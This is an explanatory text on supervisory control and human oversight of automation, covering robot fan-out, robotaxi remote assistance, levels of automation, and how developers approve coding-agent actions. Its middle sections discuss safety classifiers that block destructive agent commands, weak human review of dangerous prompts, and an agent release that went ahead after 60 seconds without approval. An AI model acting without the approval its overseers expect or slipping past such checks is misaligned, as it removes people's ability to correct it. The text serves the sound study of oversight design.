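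Only three people did each of the first four tasks, and Brooks, who had designed the system, was the only subject for the valve and the digging. The results are good evidence that an automatic routine can beat clumsy manual controls, but they are too limited to show by how much. Another evaluation, *Supervisory control of remote manipulation*, also found shorter completion times and a preference for supervision.

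Sheridan and Verplank had expected manual control to be faster for simple tasks and supervision to be faster for complex ones. Brooks and Sheridan could neither confirm nor refute this, because when they tried to rank the tasks by complexity from the completion times, the order changed with the type of control. They did notice that people asked for rests between manual runs because they were tired and bored, but did the supervised runs one after another without complaint. They hadn't planned to test this, but it suggests that supervision is less tiring and boring, an advantage that completion times don't measure. It also raises the question of what a supervisor could do while the machine needs no help.

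### One person, many machines

One answer is to supervise other machines. Suppose a robot can work alone for 9 minutes and then needs 1 minute of a person's attention. The 9 minutes are its neglect time, and the 1 minute is the interaction time. While the first robot works alone, the person can attend to nine others for a minute each and return just as the first needs help again. Dan Olsen and Michael Goodrich, who studied how people control groups of robots in the early 2000s, called the number of robots that one person can handle the fan-out:

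fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1 = 9 / 1 + 1 = 10

This is an upper limit. The person has no spare time at all, and the robots have to need help one after another at perfectly regular intervals. Mary Cummings, an engineer and former Navy pilot, and her colleagues therefore added waiting time to the formula. A robot may wait because the person is busy with another one, has not noticed that it needs help, or has to work out what it was doing. If each interaction involves 2 minutes of waiting, the result is

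fan-out = neglect time / (interaction time + waiting time) + 1 = 9 / (1 + 2) + 1 = 4

The second formula is exact if the person is occupied during the wait. Someone who spends 2 minutes understanding a robot's situation and 1 minute helping it is busy with that robot for 3 minutes in every 12, so four robots fill the whole 12 minutes.

A robot waiting in a queue is different, because the person is helping another robot during that time. With ten robots and a perfect schedule, each robot works for 9 minutes out of 10. With 12, each has to wait 2 minutes, so it works for 9 minutes out of 12. Both groups do as much work as nine robots working without a break, so the two extra robots add nothing. For a queue, the lower fan-out of 4 is therefore a choice to keep waits short. Whether it is the right choice depends on how much harm a wait does, since a 2-minute wait is harmless for a vacuum cleaner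 but not for a car stopped in a junction.

Designers can raise the fan-out, the number of machines one person can handle, by making each machine work alone for longer or by making each interaction shorter. A better display shortens interactions by helping the person understand each machine's situation after switching to it. Sheridan suggested a simulator on which the supervisor could try out a command before sending it. This could prevent mistakes, but every trial would lengthen the interaction and lower the fan-out.

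### Drone fleets

The ratio of operators to drones varies widely. The MQ-9 Reaper, a large armed drone, has a basic crew of one pilot and one sensor operator, according to the US Air Force's fact sheet. In 2016, Intel flew 500 small drones in a light show with a single pilot.

The difference comes mostly from the tasks. A Reaper crew may have to follow a vehicle whose driver can turn at any moment, so the neglect time is short. The light-show drones flew precalculated paths over an area kept clear for them. They needed almost no instructions in flight, and the pilot's main job was to watch for trouble and stop the show if necessary. This is closer to monitoring than to supervisory control, and the ratio of 500 to 1 is weak evidence of how many drones a person could direct through changing tasks.

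Under the US Federal Aviation Administration's Part 107 rules for small drones, a person may not pilot more than one drone at a time without a waiver. An operator seeking a waiver has to show that the flights will be safe. Their safety depends as much on what the drones can do without help as on the pilot's skill.

### Remote assistance for robotaxis

Driverless taxis use remote workers for situations that the software cannot resolve alone. At Waymo, the largest US operator, the car sends a request to a remote agent, who sees the view from its cameras and can suggest a route or answer a question, such as whether a road is closed. The car's software still controls the steering and brakes and can reject the suggestion. This form of supervisory control suits large fleets because the agents do not have to watch every car constantly.

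Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, said in November 2023 that its cars were in contact with remote assistants for 2 to 4 percent of their time on the road. At 3 percent, a car drives alone for 97 minutes for every 3 minutes of help, so the fan-out formula gives 97 / 3 + 1, or about 33 cars per assistant. Cruise told CNBC that it had roughly one assistant for every 15 to 20 driverless cars, about half as many cars per assistant as the formula allows.

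The spare capacity is necessary because requests do not arrive at regular intervals. If each of 20 cars needs help 3 percent of the time, independently of the others, two or more need it at once about 12 percent of the time, so a single assistant would often have to keep a car waiting. Waits are much rarer in a large pool with the same ratio of cars to assistants. With 1,000 cars and 50 assistants, an average of 30 cars need help at any moment, and the chance that more than 50 do is well under 1 in 1,000.

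Waymo told US Senator Ed Markey in February 2026 that it had about 70 remote assistance agents on duty at any time for a fleet of about 3,000 cars. That is one agent for about every 43 cars, though not every car is on the road at once. The comparison with Cruise is rough because the companies may count cars and staff differently. Both ratios exclude the people who clean the cars, collect broken-down ones or talk to passengers, so they do not show how many workers a robotaxi needs in total.

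The pool calculation also assumes that cars need help independently, which is false when they all meet the same problem. On 20 December 2025, a power cut put out traffic lights across much of San Francisco. Waymo's cars could treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes sent a request for a human agent to confirm that it was safe to proceed. According to Waymo, its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but the surge in requests created a backlog, and some cars waited long enough to add to the congestion.

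If 10 percent of 1,000 cars need help at once, 50 agents can answer only half of them immediately. A company could keep twice as many agents on duty, but most would have nothing to do on an ordinary day. Waymo instead said it would give the cars information about power cuts so that they could cross junctions with failed traffic lights more decisively. The change should reduce requests, but the cars will also cross more of those junctions without a person's confirmation.

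## Approving or vetoing what the machine proposes

Under management by consent, the machine proposes an action and waits for a person to approve it. A Waymo car does this when it stops at a dark traffic light and asks a person to confirm that it may cross. Under management by exception, the machine acts unless a person stops it. According to *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026), the NASA researcher Charles Billings described management by consent in 1991 as a way to keep pilots involved, and so at least partly aware of what is going on.

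The two arrangements give different results only when the person doesn't answer in time. Suppose the computer at the water tank reads a high level and proposes opening a drain while the operator is on the phone. Under consent the drain stays shut, so the tank may overflow if the reading was right. Under exception it opens, which wastes good water if the reading was wrong.

A designer can work out which default is cheaper. If *p* is the share of proposals that are right and nobody answers, waiting costs less on average than acting when

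(1 − *p*) × cost of a wrong action > *p* × cost of a missed action

If 97 percent of proposals are right, waiting for approval is the better default only when a wrong action does more than about 32 times (0.97 / 0.03) as much harm as missing a right one. Deleting the wrong database easily does that much more harm than deleting an old one a day late, but running an unnecessary test does not, so it makes sense to require approval only for some actions.

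Under exception, the person also needs enough time to use the veto. If it takes 20 seconds to notice a message, 30 to understand it and 5 to press stop, a 60-second window is barely enough for someone at their desk and too short for someone in the next room. Claude Code is a coding agent, a language model that can read files, run commands and change code to complete a task. On 1 July 2026, Anthropic released a version that carried on by itself if it asked for input and got no answer within 60 seconds. Alders (2026), in *Claude Code*, calls this a misfeature. A user who went to make coffee, expecting the agent to wait, could come back to find that it had gone ahead.

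### Ten levels of automation

In their 1978 work on undersea vehicles, Sheridan and Verplank also ranked arrangements like these on a ten-level scale. The table follows the version that Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000.

| Level | What the computer does | What must the person do for something to happen? |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | Decide and act |
| 2 | Lists all the options | Choose one and act |
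| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | Choose one and act |
| 4 | Suggests one option | Act on it, or on a different one |
| 5 | Suggests one option and carries it out after a yes | Approve |
| 6 | Allows a limited time for a veto, then acts | Nothing |
| 7 | Acts, then always tells the person | Nothing |
| 8 | Acts, and tells the person if asked | Nothing |
| 9 | Acts, and tells the person if it decides to | Nothing |
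| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person | Nothing |

From level 4 to level 7, the computer may do the same analysis and pick the same action, such as opening the tank's drain. The levels differ mainly in who has to act for something to happen. At level 4, the operator opens the drain. At level 5, the computer opens it if the operator presses "yes". At level 6, the computer opens it unless the operator presses "no" within 30 seconds. At level 7, the computer opens it and then tells the operator. If the operator does nothing, the drain stays closed at levels 4 and 5 but opens at levels 6 and 7.

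The rest of the scale measures other things. Levels 2 to 4 differ in how much of the choosing the computer does, and levels 7 to 10 differ mostly in how much the person finds out afterwards. A plant's computer could act alone and still report everything, or ask for approval and explain nothing, so a single number can obscure these differences.

### Four stages

Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens addressed part of this problem by dividing a job into four stages, which a designer can automate to different degrees. Shneiderman (2020) lists them in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence* as gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out.

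Claude Code shows why the division helps. By default, it used to ask for approval before running commands or changing files. In August 2026, Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced auto mode as the new default for most individual and team users. In this mode, a separate classifier program checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's environment. All other actions go ahead without a prompt.

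| Stage | What Claude Code does | With manual approval | In auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gathering information | Searches and reads the project's files | Mostly the machine | Mostly the machine |
| Analysing it | Works out how the code behaves and what is wrong | Mostly the machine | Mostly the machine |
| Deciding | Picks the next command or edit | Level 5: the user has to approve | About level 7: it goes ahead unless the classifier blocks it |
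| Acting | Runs the command or changes the file | The machine | The machine |

These scores are rough, but the two modes clearly differ in only one row. With manual approval, the user still depends on the agent for the stages before the decision. If the agent proposes deleting a folder because nothing uses it, the user's approval is an independent check only if they inspect the folder themselves. A radiologist who reads the scan as well as the software's marks on it is better able to check the software.

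Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens wanted designers to judge the automation at each stage separately, first by its effects on people's workload, situation awareness, vigilance and skill, and then by its reliability and the consequences of its mistakes. Designers' choices also affect how well people cope when the automation fails.

### What a single scale leaves out

Sheridan wrote in 2000, in a remark Shneiderman quotes, that people had taken the published descriptions of the ten levels more seriously than he expected. The US Defense Science Board concluded in 2012 that levels of autonomy were an attractive idea but an unproductive basis for planning research.

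Matthew Johnson and Jeffrey Bradshaw, who study how people and robots work together, object that a scale divides the work between person and machine and hides how much each depends on the other. For example, two coding agents can both be at level 5 when one shows only a command and asks for a yes or no, while the other also shows which files will change, what should happen and how to undo it. Those details let the user judge the proposal instead of guessing. Johnson and Bradshaw want designers to start with what each side needs to see, predict and influence in the other's work, which a level number doesn't record.

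Shneiderman argues that a single scale from human control to automation makes designers think they must give up one to get the other. He plots the two separately. Airbags and pacemakers combine high automation with low human control because nobody has time to intervene. Riding a bicycle and playing the piano combine high control with low automation because people want to do these things themselves. A surgical robot can be high on both, since its automation lets the surgeon cut more precisely. Shneiderman disagrees with Johnson about the remedy and wants designers to stop thinking of computers as teammates.

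He is right about whole systems, but largely because the person and the computer in his examples control different things. A camera sets the focus while the photographer chooses the subject. The trade-off still applies to any single decision. If an A320 pilot wants 3 g and the computers limit the aircraft to 2.5, either the pilot's command or the computers' limit has to yield.

More recent work on AI has run into the same difficulty. In *Generative AI for trustworthy systems*, Bosch, Kazman and colleagues (2026) replace a five-level model of how companies adopt AI in software engineering, which two of them had published earlier. After interviewing 18 senior practitioners, they decided that a single scale hid more than it showed. Their new model has eight dimensions, including human oversight, and a higher level is not necessarily better on any of them. They suggest that trouble comes from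 a mismatch, such as giving an AI wide authority without the means to check it. That is plausible, but nobody has tested it yet with measurements.

Scales remain useful for describing a design. From "Level 5", a buyer can tell that the system won't act without a person's approval, which isn't clear from "AI-assisted". The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* uses a scale in this way, naming five roles for the user: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. It treats the level as a deliberate choice by the developer, so a very capable agent can still be designed to wait for approval.

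Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, tried those five roles in a pilot survey, but participants found them slow and difficult to interpret. The researchers switched to a simple five-point rating of autonomy, from close supervision to independent work. Differences between developers accounted for about 28 percent of the variation in ratings, and differences between kinds of task for about 2 percent. So if we know that a company uses agents for testing, for example, we still know little about how closely its developers supervise them.

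### In the loop and on the loop

The break between levels 5 and 6 of the ten-level scale is also the line between "human in the loop" and "human on the loop". Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, distinguish the two by what the person causes. They compare the person in the loop to a gate, because the process cannot produce a result without them. The person on the loop is more like a switch, able to prevent, change or override results that the process would otherwise produce by default. Baum and Laux argue that the person's role changes in kind between the two levels, although the scale presents this step like any other.

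A person can be in the loop for one decision and on the loop for another. In Baum and Laux's example, a car needs the driver's confirmation to change lanes (in the loop) but reroutes around traffic by itself unless the driver objects (on the loop). Emergency braking is too fast for the driver to confirm or veto, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand still has some influence. Baum and Laux count this as being on the loop, along with reviewing logs afterwards to correct future behaviour. Their on-the-loop category is therefore wider than level 6, where the veto has to come before the action.

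Baum and Laux call someone an overseer only if that person is prepared and able to monitor the process and to intervene in a way that substantially reduces its risks. Someone who clicks "approve" on everything without thinking is in the loop, because the process requires their approval, but is not an overseer. Someone who watches without having to approve anything may protect people better.

Baum and Laux define oversight as outside the process, so approval alone cannot count as oversight, however careful it is. In practice, an approver who reads each proposal and refuses the bad ones does much of what most people want from an overseer. Baum and Laux accept that one person can hold both roles, but they point to a conflict between them. A developer who needs the agent to finish by five o'clock has a reason not to look for problems. They suggest adding a separate reviewer who checks patterns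 across many decisions and has no stake in any one of them.

Wilson and colleagues would rather drop the word "loop" altogether. The word fits a robot's control system, where information flows from the sensors and commands flow back to the actuators. They argue that systems that make decisions about people, for instance in finance or healthcare, have no such loop, because information comes in from many sources and the decision does not normally return to those sources. In everyday speech, keeping a colleague "in the loop" only means keeping them informed. A company can therefore advertise a human in the loop and let customers imagine that the person has control when they are only kept informed. Wilson and colleagues call this humanwashing, by analogy with greenwashing.

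Their objection is strong for a lender's software that scores an application once. It is weaker for a coding agent, which runs a command, reads the result and corrects its next step, and so closes a loop in the ordinary engineering sense. But even for a coding agent, the phrase doesn't specify what the person can see, when they can intervene or whether intervening makes any difference.

### How people approve the actions of coding agents

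Coding agents are a good test of approval because they request it often and many people use them. In Stack Overflow's 2025 survey, which Wu and colleagues cite, 31 percent of developers used AI agents. In a smaller follow-up in April 2026, 59 percent did.

Users approve nearly all permission prompts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* (2026) put the approval rate at 93 percent in March, and the company's figure was 97 percent by August. These rates do not prove that users are careless, because if one command in 1,000 is dangerous, a perfect reviewer will approve 99.9 percent of them. The share of dangerous commands that users catch is a better measure of their oversight.

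Anthropic had a research vendor test how well people review permission prompts. The 1,053 paid testers worked on coding tasks in a test environment and knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, the vendor replaced the text of one permission prompt with a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 percent, refused it. The refusal rate was about 17 percent early in a session but only about 5 percent after 50 or more prompts.

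The classifier in auto mode blocked 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 percent. It stopped 800 that the testers approved, while the testers stopped 6 that it allowed. In this test, adding human approval to the classifier would have raised the number blocked only from 937 to 943, and 110 would have got past both.

The result comes from a company justifying a change to its own product, and the testers were not working on their own code, so they had less to lose than a real user. Each tester also saw only one dangerous command, so the decline over a session comes from comparing different people. But a real user would have to be several times more careful to close the gap between 13.6 and 89 percent. Anthropic also looked at real sessions that its safety systems had flagged. Serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for appeared in 6.3 percent of the flagged sessions with manual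 approval and 2.4 percent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker because users choose their mode and may do so according to the work.

The same users object much more often when an agent shows them a plan, rejecting 39 percent of plans. *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026) found similarly frequent objections in logs that open-source developers had agreed to publish. In Claude Code sessions, users corrected the agent, rejected its work or reported a failure after 45.7 percent of turns, but interrupted it while it was working in only 4.5 percent. Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification in about 3 percent of turns.

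People evidently do pay attention, but mostly to whether the agent is doing what they want. In a survey of 203 developers by Wu and colleagues, 65 percent gave the agent misunderstanding the task as a reason for intervening, and 51 percent gave it changing more than they had asked for. Only 34 percent chose a risky or destructive command. Users can compare a plan with their own intentions, but a single shell command may mean little to them even if they read it.

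Wu and colleagues also asked how often developers approved actions without a close look. Sixty-four percent often did so for at least one kind of action, such as using the internet or reading files that might contain passwords. The rate was 61 percent among developers who reviewed code carefully and 67 percent among everyone else, a difference well within chance. Code review cannot make up for careless approval, because a command that copies a password to an outside server may leave no trace in the finished code. Developers who knew of at least one security or privacy problem with agents were more likely to approve without a close look, at 70 percent against 43 percent, even after the researchers allowed for how much people used agents. The survey relies on developers' reports of their own habits and can't establish causes, but its results suggest that warnings alone are unlikely to fix the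 problem.

Developers who inspected diffs, which show the lines an agent has changed, were less likely to approve dangerous commands or access to sensitive files. These developers may simply be more careful. Approval may also work better when people have something concrete to check, as Johnson and Bradshaw would expect.

With experience, many users stop approving actions one at a time. Anthropic's *Measuring AI Agent Autonomy in Practice* reports that new users approve everything automatically in about 20 percent of sessions, and experienced users in more than 40 percent. Experienced users also interrupt the agent more often, in 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for new users. These users have moved from management by consent to management by exception, in which the agent acts unless they intervene. That may be sensible if they are watching, but one would also expect a 9 percent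 interruption rate from people who notice only the obvious mistakes.

### When approval becomes routine

In *Habituation at the Gate*, Yu, Jia and colleagues (2026) followed 400 people over several months of 2025 as they reviewed pull requests from coding agents. A pull request is a proposed change to a shared project that someone usually has to accept before it takes effect. The approval rate rose from 30.1 percent in the first half of each person's reviews to 36.8 percent in the second, and requests for changes halved. Comments on specific lines fell by 22 percent between people's earliest tenth of reviews and their latest tenth.

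Reviewers may have approved more of the agents' code because it was getting better. Yu and colleagues had no measure of quality, so they cannot rule this out, but they did check several other explanations. The agents' changes did not get smaller, and approval of human-written changes fell over the same period, so reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. The reviewers whose approval rates rose most also tended to be the ones whose comments fell most. The typical wait for a review grew from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, which suggests a backlog more than slower reading. These figures fit habit and overwork somewhat better than justified trust, although better code would also need fewer comments.

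Close reading of every prompt is hard to keep up. Suppose a developer gets 100 prompts a day and one in 1,000 is dangerous. Spending 20 seconds on each takes 33 minutes a day, or more than five and a half hours for each dangerous command. Most people would stop reading closely long before they saw the first one. Fewer prompts, each about something that matters, would make the effort easier to justify.

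In the position paper *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue that overseeing an agent requires concentration, an up-to-date picture of what it is doing and skill at the task itself, and that prolonged use of agents weakens all three. The user has to pursue their own goal while judging the agent's safety from a stream of text that arrives faster than they can read it. As the agent does more of the work, the user gets less practice and becomes worse at judging it. The paper calls on developers to add deliberate pauses and displays that help people catch up, and on employers to rotate reviewers, teach them to recognise fatigue and preserve their skills.

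This is Bainbridge's 1983 argument applied to a new kind of machine. The evidence is stronger for the claim about attention, which fits the fall from 17 to 5 percent within a session, than for the claim about a lasting loss of skill. For the second claim, Mitchell and colleagues rely largely on studies of other kinds of AI use, such as writing essays with a chatbot. Researchers could test it directly by planting errors in agents' work over many months and checking whether the same reviewers got worse at finding them, compared with people who had kept doing the task by hand.

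Faas, Dargasz and colleagues (2026), in *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work*, studied what overseeing an AI system is like as part of an everyday job. They followed eight tutors on a university statistics course through a three-month lecture period. The tutors reviewed anonymised conversations between 159 students and an AI learning assistant. Each tutor reviewed at least five conversations a week and wrote feedback on how the assistant should have behaved. The students had already read the assistant's answers, so the tutors were not approving them. The researchers sat in on twelve weekly meetings, ran two workshops and gave out four questionnaires.

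The tutors found the workload bearable and had enough freedom in how they worked. But they disliked the repetition, could not see whether their feedback changed anything, and felt isolated from the students and from each other. The researchers then made six changes to the interface, which the tutors used in the last weeks. A filter for choosing which conversations to review made the work more interesting, and a feature for sharing cases with other tutors made them feel less alone, but they were still unsure whether their interventions mattered.

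Faas and colleagues argue from this last finding that no interface can make up for a missing connection between an overseer's corrections and the system's behaviour. That connection was almost missing in this course, because the lecturer wanted to check the quality of the feedback first and let it update the assistant only once. The argument seems right for this case, but a study of eight tutors on one course cannot show how common the problem is. The study also looked at how the work felt to the tutors rather than how many of the assistant's mistakes they caught.

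*The Oversight Fallacy* (Passi and Singh, 2026) divides the overseer's work into auditing afterwards, monitoring in real time, and steering. The tutors could only audit. A developer at a permission prompt is supposed to do all three at once, in perhaps a few seconds.

### Automation bias and joint decisions

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion even when it is wrong or other evidence contradicts it. It can also lead people to miss a problem that the machine did not flag. It is related to complacency, in which people watch a usually reliable machine less closely. Approval invites automation bias because the machine's proposal comes first. Mitchell and colleagues note that people agree with an AI's decision more readily if they see it before forming their own.

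Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes a randomised trial in which 50 professional analysts did a realistic statistical analysis with Claude Code. The researchers chose at random which option the agent would favour, and the analysts went with that option 86 percent of the time. The analysts' own preferences cannot explain such close agreement, because the agent's were random. Judgement calls of this kind can have more than one reasonable answer, so following the agent need not be a mistake, and the result is not quite automation bias. It still matters for approval, because the analysts usually adopted the agent's preference even though they had the final say.

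If people approve too easily, a person and an AI together may do no better than the AI alone. A 2024 meta-analysis by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, covering 370 comparisons from 106 experiments, found that people working with AI did worse on average than the better of the two alone. The difference was 0.23 standard deviations (95 percent confidence interval 0.07 to 0.39), or about 2 points on a test where scores typically vary by 10. Wilson and colleagues point out that the combinations did worse than the better of the two when the task was to make a decision, but did better when it was to create something. Combinations also gained when people were better than the AI at the task, and lost when the AI was better.

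A better AI can make a human-AI team perform worse than its best member would alone. Suppose a reviewer corrects half of the AI's wrong answers but also changes a tenth of its right answers to wrong ones.

| AI's accuracy alone | Right answers she leaves alone | Wrong answers she corrects | Accuracy together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 63% | 15% | 78% |
| 90% | 81% | 5% | 86% |

She is equally good in both rows, but the better AI leaves her fewer mistakes to correct and more right answers to wrongly overrule. With these numbers, she introduces more errors than she corrects once the AI is right more than about 83 percent of the time.

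This is a reason not to have a person second-guess every answer from a machine that is better at the task, but it is not a reason to abandon all approval. Every mistake counts equally in the table, but refusing a harmless command wastes a minute, while allowing a destructive one may erase a company's data. A reviewer who overrules a tenth of the machine's right answers may still be worth having if she stops the few disastrous commands. The experiments in the meta-analysis also date from 2020 to mid-2023, before people used agents like today's, and few of them resembled a long session of permission prompts.

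### What European law asks of overseers

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring, education or credit scoring. Their makers have to design them so that people can oversee them effectively and reduce the risks to health, safety and fundamental rights. As far as is appropriate to the system, the people who do this must be able to:

- understand what the system can and cannot do, and notice when it behaves abnormally
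- stay aware of automation bias
- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

Most of these are powers to correct a running system, which is why Baum and Laux read the Article as requiring a person on the loop. One exception is systems that identify people at a distance by their faces or other physical features. For these, the Article generally requires consent in the strict sense, with two people separately confirming a match before anyone acts on it.

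Baum and Laux contrast Article 14 with Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which restricts decisions based "solely" on automated processing. As worded, a company might escape that restriction by adding a person who clicks "approve" all day. Wilson and colleagues see this as an incentive to put someone nominally in the loop without saying more about what they do. Article 14 requires effective oversight, so having a person present is not enough. Mitchell and colleagues object that such rules list what overseers must be able to do but do not address whether anyone could do it at every decision. An employer can warn staff about automation bias, but in the survey by Wu and colleagues, developers who knew about the risks did not look more closely than the others.

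Under the original Act, these duties were to begin on 2 August 2026 for most high-risk systems and a year later for AI built into regulated products such as medical devices. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them to no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively, so the original dates may no longer apply.

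## Monitoring automation for failure

A person monitoring an automatic process gives it no instructions and only has to notice when something goes wrong. Bainbridge notes that an operator who detects a fault may have to take over or just call someone more experienced. Calling for help seems easy because it takes no skill at the controls.

One difficulty is that people who monitor automation get almost no feedback on how well they are watching. Inattention makes no difference until something fails, so neither the monitor nor the employer learns that the monitor has stopped watching.

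### Watching the road and answering a request

SAE International, an engineering standards body, ranks driving automation from level 0 to level 5. The driver's role changes from monitoring to responding between levels 2 and 3. At level 2, the car steers and controls its speed at the same time. According to SAE's one-page chart, *SAE J3016 Levels of Driving Automation* (2021), the driver must still supervise constantly, and steer, brake or accelerate whenever safety requires it. At level 3, the car does all the driving under limited conditions, and drivers have to drive only when the car signals them to take over.

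The full standard, SAE International's *J3016* (2021), calls the level 3 duty "receptivity" and compares it to responding to a fire alarm, which people can do without having monitored the alarm. A level 3 user must respond to a request from the car, or to an obvious failure such as a burst tyre that pulls the car to one side, but does not have to notice that the glass has fallen out of a door mirror. A level 2 driver must not wait for an alert, though SAE International allows short glances away from the road, as in ordinary driving.

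At level 3, the computer monitors its own performance, so most of the monitoring moves from the person to the computer. If the computer fails to detect a problem, it sends no request for the person to take over, and the person may have no reason to check. Safety therefore depends on how well the computer can detect its own limits.

The levels describe what the designers expect of people, not what people do, so a level 2 label is not evidence that anyone is watching the road. Under SAE International's *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (2021), a driver who fails to watch the road while using adaptive cruise control still has the role of driver.

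### Bainbridge's argument

Bainbridge argued in 1983 that monitoring can be an impossible job. Her argument has six steps:

1. Even highly motivated people cannot keep their visual attention on something where very little happens for more than about half an hour.
2. Unlikely faults are exactly this kind of event, so an automatic alarm has to detect them.
3. Someone then has to notice when the alarm system itself fails, and operators will not watch it well if it has worked for a long time.
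4. The company installed the computer because it does the job better than the operator. If the rules for a decision can be written out in full, a computer can apply them faster and more exactly, and take more factors into account.
5. The operator therefore cannot check in real time that the computer is following its rules, and can judge only whether its decisions look acceptable.
6. If the company chose a computer because human judgement was not good enough, the operator's judgement is a poor guide to which decisions to accept.

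Steps 1 to 3 are about attention, and steps 4 to 6 are about competence. These problems are independent, since people would struggle to watch even a very simple machine for hours, and operators whose attention never lapsed would still struggle to check a computer that makes better decisions than they do.

Managers sometimes try to hold operators' attention by making them keep a log, but Bainbridge argues that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are.

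### Vigilance

The evidence for step 1 goes back to the 1940s, when the psychologist Norman Mackworth, working for the Royal Air Force, studied why radar operators missed faint signals during long watches. His volunteers sat alone for two hours and watched a pointer move around a blank clock face, one small step per second. They had to press a key whenever the pointer jumped twice the usual distance, which happened 12 times in each half hour, or once in every 150 movements.

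The volunteers missed about 16 percent of the double jumps in the first half hour and about 26 percent in the second. The miss rate then barely changed, reaching about 28 percent in the last half hour. Psychologists call this decline in detection the vigilance decrement. Mackworth prevented it by letting people rest every other half hour, or by telling them each time whether they had been right.

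These results support a weaker claim than Bainbridge's "humanly impossible". Attention got worse after half an hour, but the volunteers still caught nearly three-quarters of the signals at the end of two hours.

Real monitors may do worse than people taking the clock test, because plant failures are much rarer than the test's one in 150 observations and nobody tells the operator about the ones he missed. But a fault such as a stuck gauge lasts, unlike the clock's momentary double jump, so an operator who keeps checking has more than one chance to notice it. If he has a 70 percent chance at each check, and the checks are independent, three checks give him a 97 percent chance.

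### Complacency

In 1993, Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh used a simple flight simulation to test for complacency, the habit of checking a usually reliable machine too little. In four 30-minute sessions, volunteers steered with a joystick and managed the fuel by hand while an automatic routine looked for engine malfunctions and corrected them. The routine missed some, and the volunteers had to catch those.

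For some volunteers, the automated routine detected a constant share of malfunctions, either 87.5 or 56.25 percent. For others, its reliability switched between these two levels every ten minutes. Volunteers in the constant-reliability group caught only about a third of the malfunctions the routine missed, while those in the variable-reliability group caught about four-fifths. The difference appeared after about 20 minutes. In a second experiment, volunteers only had to watch the engine, and they caught nearly all the failures whether or not the reliability varied.

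The second experiment suggests that people can monitor automation, but they did badly when they had other work to do and the machine gave them no reason to keep checking it. Even the better routine failed about every five minutes, much more often than a marketable product would. Improving a machine can make people worse at monitoring it, because they detect failures less well when failures are rare, as the NTSB concluded after reviewing this research in *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019).

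Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki argued in 2000 that a missed failure does not prove complacency. Someone with several tasks has to divide their attention, and it is sensible to look less often at the most reliable instrument. If a fault shows for 10 seconds, an operator who can look only every 30 seconds will miss two faults in three, however conscientious they are. To show complacency, an experimenter has to show that people looked less often than they should have, given their other tasks. This is a fair objection to blaming operators, but designers still have a problem to solve, because the failure goes unnoticed whether or not the operator was complacent.

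### Do people in control notice more?

A person who controls a process by hand might notice faults sooner, because each correction also tests how the process responds. Colin Kessel and Christopher Wickens tested this idea in 1982. Some volunteers did a tracking task by hand, and others watched an autopilot do it. Both groups had to report sudden changes in how the process responded to the controls. The volunteers who controlled the process by hand detected these changes faster and more accurately.

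Kessel and Wickens then had some of the controllers watch the autopilot. Those controllers detected failures better than people who had only ever watched, so part of their advantage came from what they had learned about the process by controlling it. Practice at watching did not similarly help people who switched to controlling.

Arye Ephrath and Laurence Young got a more mixed result in a chapter published in 1981. According to Bainbridge, overall performance was better under manual control when people had a single loop to control, but better with an autopilot in a complex cockpit simulator. The likely reason is workload, since a pilot who is steering learns more about the aircraft but has less attention for everything else, and in a busy cockpit the second effect can outweigh the first.

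Bainbridge adds that manual operators notice odd behaviour in the variables they use for control, but may be as poor as people monitoring automation at noticing changes in other variables. Someone who controls one loop manually may therefore still miss a fault in another.

### The arithmetic of alarms

An alarm can watch for rare faults if people cannot, and Bainbridge recommends one whenever someone has to notice an unlikely event quickly. But even an accurate alarm produces mostly false alarms when faults are rare.

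Suppose that a fault is present in 1 of every 1,000 checks. The alarm sounds for 99 percent of faults, and also for 1 percent of checks where nothing is wrong. In 100,000 checks there are 100 faults, and the alarm catches 99 of them. There are also 99,900 checks without a fault, and the alarm sounds for 999 of those. The share of alarms that are real is

99 / (99 + 999) ≈ 9 percent

With one check a minute, the operator hears about 16 alarms a day, of which one or two are real. The table shows the effects of changing the alarm.

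| Alarm | Faults caught, of 100 | False alarms in 100,000 checks | Share of alarms that are real |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catches 99%, with a 1% false-alarm rate | 99 | 999 | 9% |
| Catches every fault, with a 1% false-alarm rate | 100 | 999 | 9% |
| Catches 90%, with a 0.1% false-alarm rate | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| Sounds only if two independent 99% alarms agree | 98 | 10 | 91% |

An operator can trust an alarm much more if it gives fewer false alarms, even if it then misses more faults. Adjusting it to catch the last fault barely increases that trust.

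How much this matters depends on what operators do when an alarm sounds. In experiments in the 1990s, James Bliss and his colleagues found that most people respond to about the same percentage of alarms as are true. An operator who did this with the first alarm in the table would respond to 9 percent of the 99 real alarms and deal with only about 9 faults. With the third alarm, which is less sensitive, the same operator would respond to 47 percent of 90 and deal with about 43. A good operator could do better by checking other instruments first, but this takes time and assumes that those instruments work.

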